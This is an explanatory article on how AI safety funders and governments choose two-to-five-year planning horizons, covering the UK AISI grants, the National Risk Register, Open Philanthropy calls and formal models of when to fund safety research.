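# Planning AI Safety Work Two to Five Years Ahead, and Why Forecasts over That Window Are Uncertain

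## What a planning horizon of two to five years means

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, deliberate misuse or society's reliance on them. Research takes time, so funders have to decide how far ahead to look. A planning horizon is the future period whose risks a funder or researcher decides to prepare for, and some AI safety funders have settled on roughly two to five years.

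The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, opened a call for proposals for its *Systemic Safety Grants* in October 2024. About twenty teams could each receive up to £200,000 to spend over the twelve months from 5 February 2025. A hypothetical applicant might want to study what happens when thousands of AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf with little supervision) trade for competing banks in the same market. The team would have to finish by early 2026, but in late 2024 it would have no such market to study.

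To judge the application, the funder has to guess when agents will be good enough for the job, when banks will let them do it, and when something could go wrong as a result. It then has to compare those guesses with when the team will have something usable. People often use the word "horizon" for all of these, though it already has another technical meaning in AI.

### The basic terms

A timeline is a forecast of when a named AI capability will arrive. The best timelines give a probability distribution over dates (say 10% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2034) rather than a single year. Many published timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They wrote the report for RAND,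 an American policy research organisation, and disclose that language models drafted most of the text under human direction and checking. The report is more useful here for its distinctions than as independent evidence.

A planning horizon is the period a funder plans for, and usually not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A funder that thinks AGI is thirty years away may still plan five years ahead, because less capable systems can do damage in the meantime.

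A trajectory is an assumed path of capability, deployment or both over time. It covers the years before an event as well as the event's date, whereas a timeline gives only the date. Two forecasters can agree that some capability will arrive in 2030 while one expects steady progress until then and the other expects very little before a sudden jump. They would give a funder quite different advice about 2027, even though they share a timeline.

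Task horizon is the term most likely to cause confusion. It refers to a measure that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calls "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It runs the model on each task six times, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

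A task horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of someone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them automatically, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. The professionals who set the human times start each task without knowing the project, so an employee who knows it would often be faster. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to hand work over to a model. METR (2026) points out that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating.

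According to that note, a task horizon of three years is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project unaided. The note says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a human. A planning horizon of three years is unambiguous because it refers to calendar time.

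A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ties the frontier to "today's most advanced AI", so a model can leave the frontier without changing. A funder that asks for work on the frontier models of 2028 is asking about models that nobody can yet test.

Deployment risk is harm that depends on how an AI system is used, by whom and with what access, as well as on what it can do. Deployment means putting a system into operational use, which a developer can do internally long before releasing it to the public. AISI gave examples of capability testing and deployment work in its launch post for the 2024 grants. A capability test measures how much a model could help with a cyberattack. Work on deployment covers how vulnerable the power grid or the hospital network is to such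 an attack, and how to make it less so. Models can become more capable while the harm they do falls, if a country has patched its systems.

### Three dates inside one horizon

A claim that a risk is "three years away" could refer to when a model first has the relevant capability, when many people use it, or when harm follows. Sarma and colleagues think mixing up such dates is a major source of confusion in AGI forecasting, and their framework separates when a capability exists, when it is put into operation, and when it begins to transform society. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability while economists tend to forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

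The length of the gap between an AI capability's arrival and its widespread use is uncertain. According to economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, which required no new infrastructure from its users, reached 100 million of them within two months of its launch. A planner who assumes the factory pattern would put most deployment risk well outside a five-year window, while one who assumes the ChatGPT pattern would treat capability and use as nearly simultaneous. Neither case settles the question, because a person can open a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants to rebuild its procedures around one has to retrain staff and work out who is liable.

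Transformation is also too broad a target for safety work, since it includes good effects. Safety planning depends on when harm could occur, which can be before AI is widely adopted. A single group could use a model to break into a computer network even if nobody else had adopted it, so the date to watch for misuse by a few people is when models become capable of it. Harm from misplaced trust in AI medical advice grows with the number of patients and doctors who rely on it, which makes the date of wide use more important for over-reliance.

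The date a capability arrives is hard to pin down. A capability probably exists first inside the company that built the model, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about systems that companies use only internally. The public sees a release date or the date of a published test, and either can come months later.

### Research lag

Research lag is the time from starting a safety project to having its result in use. The AISI call gives a rough minimum. Applications opened on 15 October 2024, and funded work could begin 113 days later, on 5 February 2025. A twelve-month project starting then would finish in February 2026. A ministry or bank would still have to adopt the result, which has no fixed timetable.

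Longer projects run into simple arithmetic. Take an invented three-year project that starts in January 2025 and addresses a harm that becomes possible two years later:

January 2025, project starts → January 2027, harm becomes possible → January 2028, result comes into use

A project that starts at date *s* with research lag *L* is on time for a harm that begins at date *H* only if *s* + *L* ≤ *H*. A funder does not know *H*, so it can only estimate the chance that the project will be ready in time. If it thought the harm was equally likely to begin at any moment between two and five years from now, a three-year project started now would have a two-in-three chance of being ready, and a four-year project would have a one-in-three chance. A one-year project would always be ready, but it might be too small to help.

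Late work still has value, because most harms continue or recur after they begin. A defence against AI-written fraud that arrives a year after the fraud began still protects everyone the fraudsters have not yet reached. A year's delay matters much more when the harm is a single catastrophe.

Some projects also cannot start as early as the funder would like. If a team has to experiment on a model that actually has the capability, it can work only between the date the capability appears and the date of the harm. Waiting for good evidence shortens the time left in the same way. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for evidence leaves people exposed.

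### Forecasts, planning assumptions and deep uncertainty

"This will probably happen" is a forecast, while "we prepare as if this could happen" is a planning assumption. A forecaster can turn out to be wrong, and over many forecasts one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A planning assumption can be sensible even if the event never happens. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners argue about how likely a given war is, but work out a response without waiting for agreement.

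Real documents mix planning assumptions with forecasts. In its launch post, AISI wanted to be "prepared for the possibility" of continued rapid progress, which is a planning assumption. Later in the post, it wrote "we assume AI models will become increasingly capable", which reads more like a forecast.

A funder that uses planning assumptions still has to make some predictions, because a budget covers only so many possibilities and somebody has to decide which ones are plausible. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI wrote that it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that may take much longer than five years to develop. That preference relied on an implicit forecast of how likely those capabilities were to arrive sooner.

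How much such probabilities can be trusted depends on the kind of uncertainty. A life insurer faces ordinary risk. It cannot predict who will die this year, but it has long records and a good idea of how many people will. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses a wider definition that also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities more important and harder to handle than other uncertainties. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that planners facing deep uncertainty need more than traditional prediction-based analysis, and recommends methods that do not rely on a single best estimate of the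 future.

AI progress over the next few years looks only partly predictable. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics. It is harder to predict what the resulting models will be able to do, and people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply, with little expert consensus on which is most likely. A strict Bayesian would argue that a funder who ranks projects is already acting on some probabilities and might as well write them down. That seems right, although the written estimates may still be unreliable.

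### How people measure AI progress

A benchmark is a standardised test, such as a fixed set of mathematics problems, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A high score can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if the test is tidier than the work it represents. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If this happens halfway through a planning horizon, the benchmark provides no useful measurements for the second half.

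Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the weeks or months in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, developers then refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem that a program can check. They can also let the finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Both methods can improve a model's abilities without a larger pre-training run, so a forecast that tracks only pre-training compute will miss some of the progress.

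A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months doubles every *d* months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's task horizon is one hour today and that two analysts disagree about whether it doubles every six or twelve months.

| Doubling time | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 hour | 16 hours | 1,024 hours |
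| 12 months | 1 hour | 4 hours | 32 hours |

The two analysts' forecasts of the length of task models can manage differ by a factor of four at two years and a factor of 32 at five years. By then, one analyst expects models to manage tasks of about six working months, while the other expects about four working days. The gap in dates is smaller but still awkward, since the first analyst expects models to manage sixteen-hour tasks in two years and the second expects it in four.

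### What each kind of evidence could show

Documents from funders and governments record which window each body chose and what it expected to happen in that time, but they cannot show that the choice was sound. Researchers use formal models to calculate where effort does the most good, given probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. The models can expose a bad inference, but those probabilities have to come from elsewhere. The calculation also requires an estimate of leverage, which is how much one unit of safety work changes the outcome if a given timeline is correct.

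Measured trends help estimate when a capability will arrive, as long as the trend holds and the test resembles the work that matters. Experiments in which researchers predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it test the narrower question of whether forecasters can do this even when they know the size of the model and the data. Forecasts whose outcomes are now known provide the only direct check on calibration, and they are most informative about short-range questions with clear answers.

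None of this helps much in predicting when AI systems will be used or cause harm. The evidence for those dates is deployment data, field trials with real workers, and incident reports, all of which describe systems already in use. Case histories of safety programmes can show what happened to work that assumed the wrong trajectory, but there are few of them and each programme had its own circumstances. Some planners try to avoid relying on a single date by writing several scenarios or by making if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective measure once somebody observes a stated capability. Evidence about those methods would have to show that people do observe the capability early enough to act.

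## The horizons that funders, governments and developers have written down

Many bodies that fund AI safety work or plan for AI risks have written down a time horizon, but few explain why they chose it. The UK's systemic safety grants are the clearest example of a two-to-five-year window. Other funders and governments chose quite different periods, and comparing them helps to test possible reasons for these choices.

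### The UK's systemic safety grants

In its October 2024 guidance for applicants, AISI wrote that it was open to "a range of plausible assumptions" about how AI would develop and be deployed over the next two to five years. That puts the end of the period somewhere between October 2026 and October 2029. AISI then listed five things it expected in the near term:

- more sectors of the economy would probably take up AI
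- models would become able to take actions for their users
- models would get better at generating audio and video
- models might become more personalised to a user's tastes and beliefs
- AI models would interact with one another in more situations

These five expectations are cautious. None includes a number or a date, two include "likely" or "may", and it's hard to imagine AI-generated video not improving by 2029. They are more useful as planning assumptions than as forecasts, because each gives a researcher something to study. Applicants could also propose their own assumptions if they were plausible, but AISI didn't define "plausible".

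AISI's two-to-five-year window covers when AI is developed and used, not when the harm occurs. In its launch post, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, AISI said it wanted to be ready for much wider adoption across the economy in the next two to five years. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the same window for when healthcare, finance and energy services may use AI. If a hospital adopts an AI diagnostic tool in 2028 and the damage only appears in 2031, a project addressing that damage would still fit AISI's wording.

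AISI's sample problem statement shows how it expected applicants to use the window. The sample describes how chatbots are currently used to give legal and medical advice, then predicts that within two to five years professionals will probably rely on them more widely and for more critical decisions. This prediction explains why a problem that is still fairly small deserves funding now. The sample also lists what is missing, such as standard ways to monitor how much people rely on the advice.

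The outer limit was flexible. AISI was less interested in distant capabilities, but its example questions included how situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and what situation it is in) and self-modification might change the way AI agents interact. AISI was stricter about subject than about the time window, and it excluded work on the models themselves, such as training a model to make fewer factual errors.

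AISI gave no reason for choosing two years or five. Wanting to prepare for rapid progress is a reason to look ahead, but it would support a ten-year window just as well.

It is also unclear whether the window affected which projects were funded. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government announces research programme to drive AI safety* (2024), the first phase was worth £4 million of a total fund of £8.5 million, and assessors would look at the problems each project could solve and the risks it addressed. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, AISI described the 20 winning projects as research to protect critical infrastructure and the wider systems that society depends on. The list of winners isn't enough to tell whether the window mattered, because a proposal about superintelligence in 2040 might have been rejected for its time horizon or for its subject. Finding out would require the assessors'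 scores and the rejected applications.

AISI's *Grants* page gives no such window for its next call, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for "pressing, unresolved questions" in AI safety and security. This may be because many of the problems the fund covers already exist. In 2025, for example, people were trying to get round the safeguards on AI models, so a researcher who wanted to stop them didn't need to forecast anything.

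### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The UK government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version, and estimate the chance of it happening at least once within a set period. The *National Risk Register 2020* (2020) covered the next two years for both malicious and non-malicious risks.

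In the 2023 National Risk Register, the government kept the two-year period for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, but extended it to five years for non-malicious ones, such as floods and industrial accidents. In *About the National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office explained that officials could assess non-malicious risks "with confidence over a longer timeframe", but gave no separate reason for keeping malicious risks at two years. The government gave one in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, published in July 2026, saying that malicious threats can change much more quickly. The two periods have not changed since 2023.

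Officials also estimate the two kinds of risk differently, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. They use data, modelling and expert analysis for non-malicious risks, but for malicious ones they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. The different periods make sense as a judgement about how long an estimate stays useful, since a river's past floods are a decent guide to its future ones, while a group of hackers can buy a new tool next month.

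They do cause a problem when readers compare the scores. The Cabinet Office converts every likelihood to a five-point scale so that people can compare risks like for like. A chance of 5–25% scores 4 and anything above 25% scores 5. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 10% chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years:

- attack, over two years: 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which scores 4
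- accident, over five years: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, which scores 5

The accident looks more likely only because officials assessed it over more years. A funder that compared the likelihood of AI misuse over two years with that of AI accidents over five would make the same mistake unless it converted both to a common period.

The register's reasoning also leaves out preparation time. A government may be able to foresee attacks only two years ahead but need six years to replace a vulnerable computer system. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* reports that officials now revise the assessments several times a year. Frequent updates help with the limited foresight, but they don't speed up the replacement.

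### Why AI was a "chronic" risk

This system has no separate two-year or five-year estimate for AI, because the government classes AI as a chronic risk. An acute risk is a distinct event that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire. A chronic risk is a continuous problem that gradually damages the economy, security or people's way of life, such as antimicrobial resistance. The government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023 because it manages them mostly through policy changes, and the register is for emergency planners.

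The Cabinet Office acknowledged at the time that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks. Its examples, misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness, look chronic. A sudden failure of many AI systems at once would look much more like an acute risk, such as a power cut.

In July 2025, the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them. The government left out probabilities, explaining that estimates of likelihood and impact work less well for systemic and enduring risks. The AI chapter separates short-term developments from longer-term uncertainties but gives no dates for either. In the short term, AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust, and easier access to models could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties include the scale of job losses and a possible arms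 race between countries.

The document offers organisations a planning exercise in which a group picks several chronic risks, writes a scenario that combines them, and works out the consequences at one year, two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years ahead. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms all try to hire security staff at once, and there aren't enough of them. The exercise helps groups find knock-on effects, but it doesn't require them to estimate how likely those effects are.

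Older government guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told officials to write the worst-case scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period. For AI, that might mean asking how likely it is that losses from AI-assisted fraud will double within five years. Forecasters already try to answer many questions that are at least as hard, so the government gives no probability for AI partly because of the method it chose and partly because of the subject.

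The 2026 edition of the register covers AI indirectly, as something that makes familiar emergencies worse. The UK government says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and that the departments responsible for each acute risk now have to show how chronic risks, including AI, aggravate it. This approach is less suited to an emergency that an AI system starts by itself.

In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can't correct or stop. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) replied that AI is among the chronic risks and that the science and technology department covers loss of control in a separate AI risk register. He gave no period or likelihood. Loss of control would fit awkwardly in the main register because the method for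 attacks starts from a human enemy's intent, and the method for accidents relies on data that hardly exist for this kind of event.

### Longer outlooks and short grants

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has written about much longer periods. In its AI governance *Request for proposals*, open in 2024, it thought AI systems could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)". It gave no reason for choosing 15, and the "e.g." suggests that it meant the number only as an example. A first grant would typically last only one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy would consider renewing it once there was more evidence that the project was succeeding.

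In its 2025 call for technical research, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy reported that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It also thought it prudent to plan for the possibility that AI could automate most of the tasks of today's knowledge workers "in just a few years", because the range of tasks AI agents could do was growing every few months. Individual projects under the call would typically run for six months to two years.

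Part of that money was for safety methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. Fundamental research of this kind often takes many years or even decades to produce anything usable, which may be too late if human-level AI is only a few years off. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy gave three ways the work could still be useful. AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, or society might decide to slow its development. If progress stays fast, AI assistants might speed up the safety research too, and today's work would give them a better starting point.

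The third possibility is the most doubtful, because it requires assistants that are good enough to do the research and trustworthy enough for people to believe the results. Still, by this argument, a funder can reasonably back a project whose research lag is longer than the funder's shortest timeline, as long as there is a decent chance that one of the three possibilities comes true.

Open Philanthropy nonetheless set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and its favourite topics were mostly experiments on existing language models. It says its list of topics was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well, so the emphasis may not reflect a preference for near-term work.

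The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to sorting risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and to estimating when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

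The Code therefore sets no fixed number of years. A company has as long to prepare as it expects to take to reach the next tier, whether that is four months or five years. This ties preparation to a capability much more closely than a calendar window does, but it relies on the company's own estimate, and the company may prefer not to alarm its regulator.

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026* about risks over three periods: in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036.

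| Body and document | Date | Window | What the window covers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, systemic safety grants | October 2024 | 2–5 years | How AI develops and people deploy it | None for the numbers |
| Cabinet Office, non-malicious risks | Since 2023 | 5 years | Chance of a worst-case event | Officials can assess these risks with confidence for longer |
| UK government, malicious risks | 2020 or earlier, kept in 2026 | 2 years | Chance of a worst-case attack | Threats change faster (stated in 2026) |
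| UK government, chronic risks exercise | July 2025 | 1 to 20 years, in steps | Consequences of a scenario | None for the steps |
| Open Philanthropy, governance call | 2024 | 15 years, as an example | Catastrophic harm from AI | None for the number |
| Open Philanthropy, technical call | 2025 | "A few years" and a decade | Automation of most knowledge work; human-level AI | Recent pace of progress; researchers' expectations |
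| *Global Risks Report 2026* | 2026 | Current year, 2 years, 10 years | Risks as experts see them | To balance current crises with longer-term priorities |

### Possible reasons for two to five years

Foreseeability is the only reason in the table that explains why a window should have a particular limit, and it might explain AISI's choice too. AISI admitted that future risks from AI "remain largely unknown", and the further ahead one looks, the less one knows. But the risk register applies this idea more fully by using different periods for different kinds of risk, while AISI used one range for everything from market manipulation to over-reliance on medical chatbots. The ends of AISI's range match the register's two periods exactly, though this could easily be a coincidence, since AISI's guidance never mentions the register.

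The length of the grants is a weaker explanation for a short horizon, because Open Philanthropy funded projects of similar length while writing about periods of 10 and 15 years. AISI's timing was still sensible, since its twelve-month projects would finish around February 2026, leaving 8 to 44 months to use the results before the window closed.

Budgets probably influenced the grants more than the window. AISI released the money in phases, and according to C2D3's *Seed grant*, a notice to Cambridge researchers, it planned to follow the first small awards with more substantial ones. A new programme with £4 million to spend has good reason to start with one-year projects, but its budget doesn't explain why it would look five years ahead rather than three or eight.

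Accountability could also favour a shorter window, since a public body that plans for 2028 will probably still exist then to answer for its plan. But people can only hold it to a forecast they can check. The risk register's percentages allow this in principle. If officials assign a 5–25% chance to each of 20 separate scenarios, between one and five of them should happen on average. AISI's five expectations are too vague to test this way, so if it chose the window for accountability, it also needed to state them more precisely.

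The explanation is probably more mundane. AISI was trying to attract people from engineering, social science and other fields who had perhaps never applied for AI safety money, and they would want to know how speculative they could be. With the phrase "the next 2–5 years", AISI told them to go beyond the chatbots of 2024 without writing about superintelligence. A window of three to six years would have worked about as well.

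## Formal models of which horizon to plan for

A loose window is enough for telling applicants what to write about, but it doesn't help a funder much in choosing between a one-year project and a six-year one. Several researchers have tried to model this kind of choice mathematically. Their models have a lot in common but give quite different answers, mostly because they depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

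### The basic model

The simplest model asks what a project would be worth if the risk arrived at each possible date, then averages over the dates:

value = sum over dates of (probability × leverage × usefulness)

The probability that the risk arrives on a given date comes from a forecast. Leverage is the difference one unit of work makes if the risk does arrive then, and it tends to be higher when few other people are working on the problem. Usefulness is how much the project has to offer by that date. A project with a long research lag offers little at first, and a finished project can become less useful as the technology changes.

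In this invented example, a risk will arrive within two years, in two to five years, or later, and a funder can pay for only one of three projects. The table gives leverage multiplied by usefulness, in arbitrary units and averaged over each period.

| Project | Risk arrives within 2 years | In years 2–5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Three-year | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Six-year | 0 | 0 | 4 |

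If the funder puts the probabilities of the three periods at 30%, 30% and 40%, the quick project is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same sum gives the other values:

| Probabilities | Quick | Three-year | Six-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The best project changes each time. With probabilities of 50/30/20, the three-year project is the best choice even though it would be useless in the most likely period. A funder that planned only for the most likely period would have chosen the quick project and got less for its money.

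Leverage can change the choice as much as probability can, so two funders who agree on timelines can still disagree about what to fund. With the 30/30/40 split, the quick project would overtake the six-year one if leverage in the first two years were just over four times as high.

The example assigns zero value to late work, but late work can still reduce continuing harms. If late projects kept a quarter of their value, the six-year project would be worth the most even with 70/20/10, at 1.3 compared with 0.95 for the three-year project and 0.92 for the quick one. The published models mostly concern AGI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), so they probably overstate the loss from lateness for a funder worried about fraud or bad medical advice.

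### Nearsightedness

The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe. She might later find that another part of the problem was critical, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

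At the time, he expected most of the risk from AI to be decades away. He therefore recommended spending the next ten years mainly on attracting people, training them and setting priorities, and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards. He thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, and the recruits could work on whatever turned out to matter. He made a partial exception for research whose many stages have to happen in order, but he wasn't sure how early it would need to start.

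Ord asked when to work on a distant risk. If a risk is three years away, researchers can't wait ten years to understand it better, and they can already see roughly which systems are involved. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant risks clearly, then becomes a reason to favour near risks over distant ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in the Future of Life Institute interview *Optimizing AI Safety Research*. The article gives the example of researchers who spend years making neural networks safe and transparent, and then AGI arrives with a completely different design.

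Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument into a formula. He compared a little extra work on AI that arrives soon (S, within 20 years) with a little extra work on AI that arrives later (L, 20 to 70 years away). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If it is equally likely to take about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of researchers' time, going from 100 to 1,000 buys as much chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of one extra year is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work the problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer. This gives:

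v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *v* is the value of the extra work, *p* is the probability of each scenario, and *n* is how relevant today's work would be to that scenario. *n* corresponds to usefulness in the basic model, and 1/*r* corresponds to leverage.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues, with median ratios of 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as later AI, but their estimates implied that extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, because they expected the later problem to get ten times as much work.

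That version assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that each problem attracts new work in proportion to the work already done on it. A 1% boost today then remains a 1% boost whenever AI arrives, so future work drops out of the formula and only past work counts. By the median estimate, later AI had received about three times as much work as early AI, so the answer became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on later AI the better choice.

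He chose the two versions to err in different directions and thought the truth was probably between them. He cautiously concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more on early AI.

Even that depends heavily on individual guesses. His five estimates of r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest makes early work less than half as valuable as later work, and the highest makes it about ten times as valuable. The two are equally valuable at a ratio of about 3. Researchers can count the work already done on each problem, but they have to use judgement to estimate how much will be done over the next fifty years. The assumption about how success depends on effort is also a judgement, since it describes people's ignorance of the problem rather than anything they have measured.

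The formula would work just as well for comparing years two to five with years five to twenty, but it would need new estimates because Cotton-Barratt counted both periods as "soon".

### How fast to spend the money

A funder also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk. (The movement tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and has paid for a lot of AI safety work.) The model has four steps:

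1. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers. The rest earns a return.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Both stocks lose value over time, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.
3. The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work does little at very low or very high levels and most in the middle.
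4. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of success.

The quantity to maximise is

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and *d* is a discount rate for other disasters that would make the work pointless. This is close to the basic model, except that the funder chooses a schedule rather than a project.

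Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty partly by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately: 25% for easy, 10% for medium and 4% for hard. These are the best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money each year:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
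| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Shorter timelines always mean faster spending. A hard problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near but to save if AGI is further off, probably because the funder can then build up enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

The benefit of following the best schedule varies even more than the rates do. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the result by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

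Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His October 2022 estimate of the movement's wealth was soon out of date. More than half of it was $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. If the movement has less money, the best strategy in the model is to spend more slowly.

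Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs. The best fixed rate was then 4–6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with an aggressive timeline. It seems fairly safe to conclude that shorter timelines favour faster spending, but the 35% figure depends on particular guesses.

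A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount rate was much too high, and a lower rate would favour slower spending. The commenter was also puzzled that, in an alternative version of the model, the funder works hardest after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. This result may be reasonable, because the funder's resources keep growing after that year while the probability of AGI arriving in any particular year falls only slowly.

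More seriously, the model largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer expected this to be its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The spending rate is also little help in choosing projects, since a funder could spend a third of its money this year on an institute that takes ten years to produce anything.

### Do short timelines have more leverage?

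A funder that thinks early AGI is unlikely might still plan for it if its money would do more good in that case. People usually argue that it would because short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines both reasons by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

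Forethought accepts that the problem will be more neglected if the deadline is early, because fewer people will have worked on it. But it argues that a later deadline gives funders and researchers more time to build up resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six.

This growth could make a grant today more or less valuable. If the grant helps cause the growth, for example by training people who go on to train others, its effect grows too. If the growth would happen anyway, the same grant becomes a smaller part of a larger effort. Cotton-Barratt's two versions gave opposite answers for the same reason. Past growth rates can be measured, but it is much harder to establish how much of the growth came from early grants.

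Forethought mostly agrees that takeover is more likely on short timelines, because it expects AI to improve faster in that case, leaving institutions less time to react. But it also says that early AGI would probably learn from human writing, as today's models do, which may make it easier to align than some later kind of AI.

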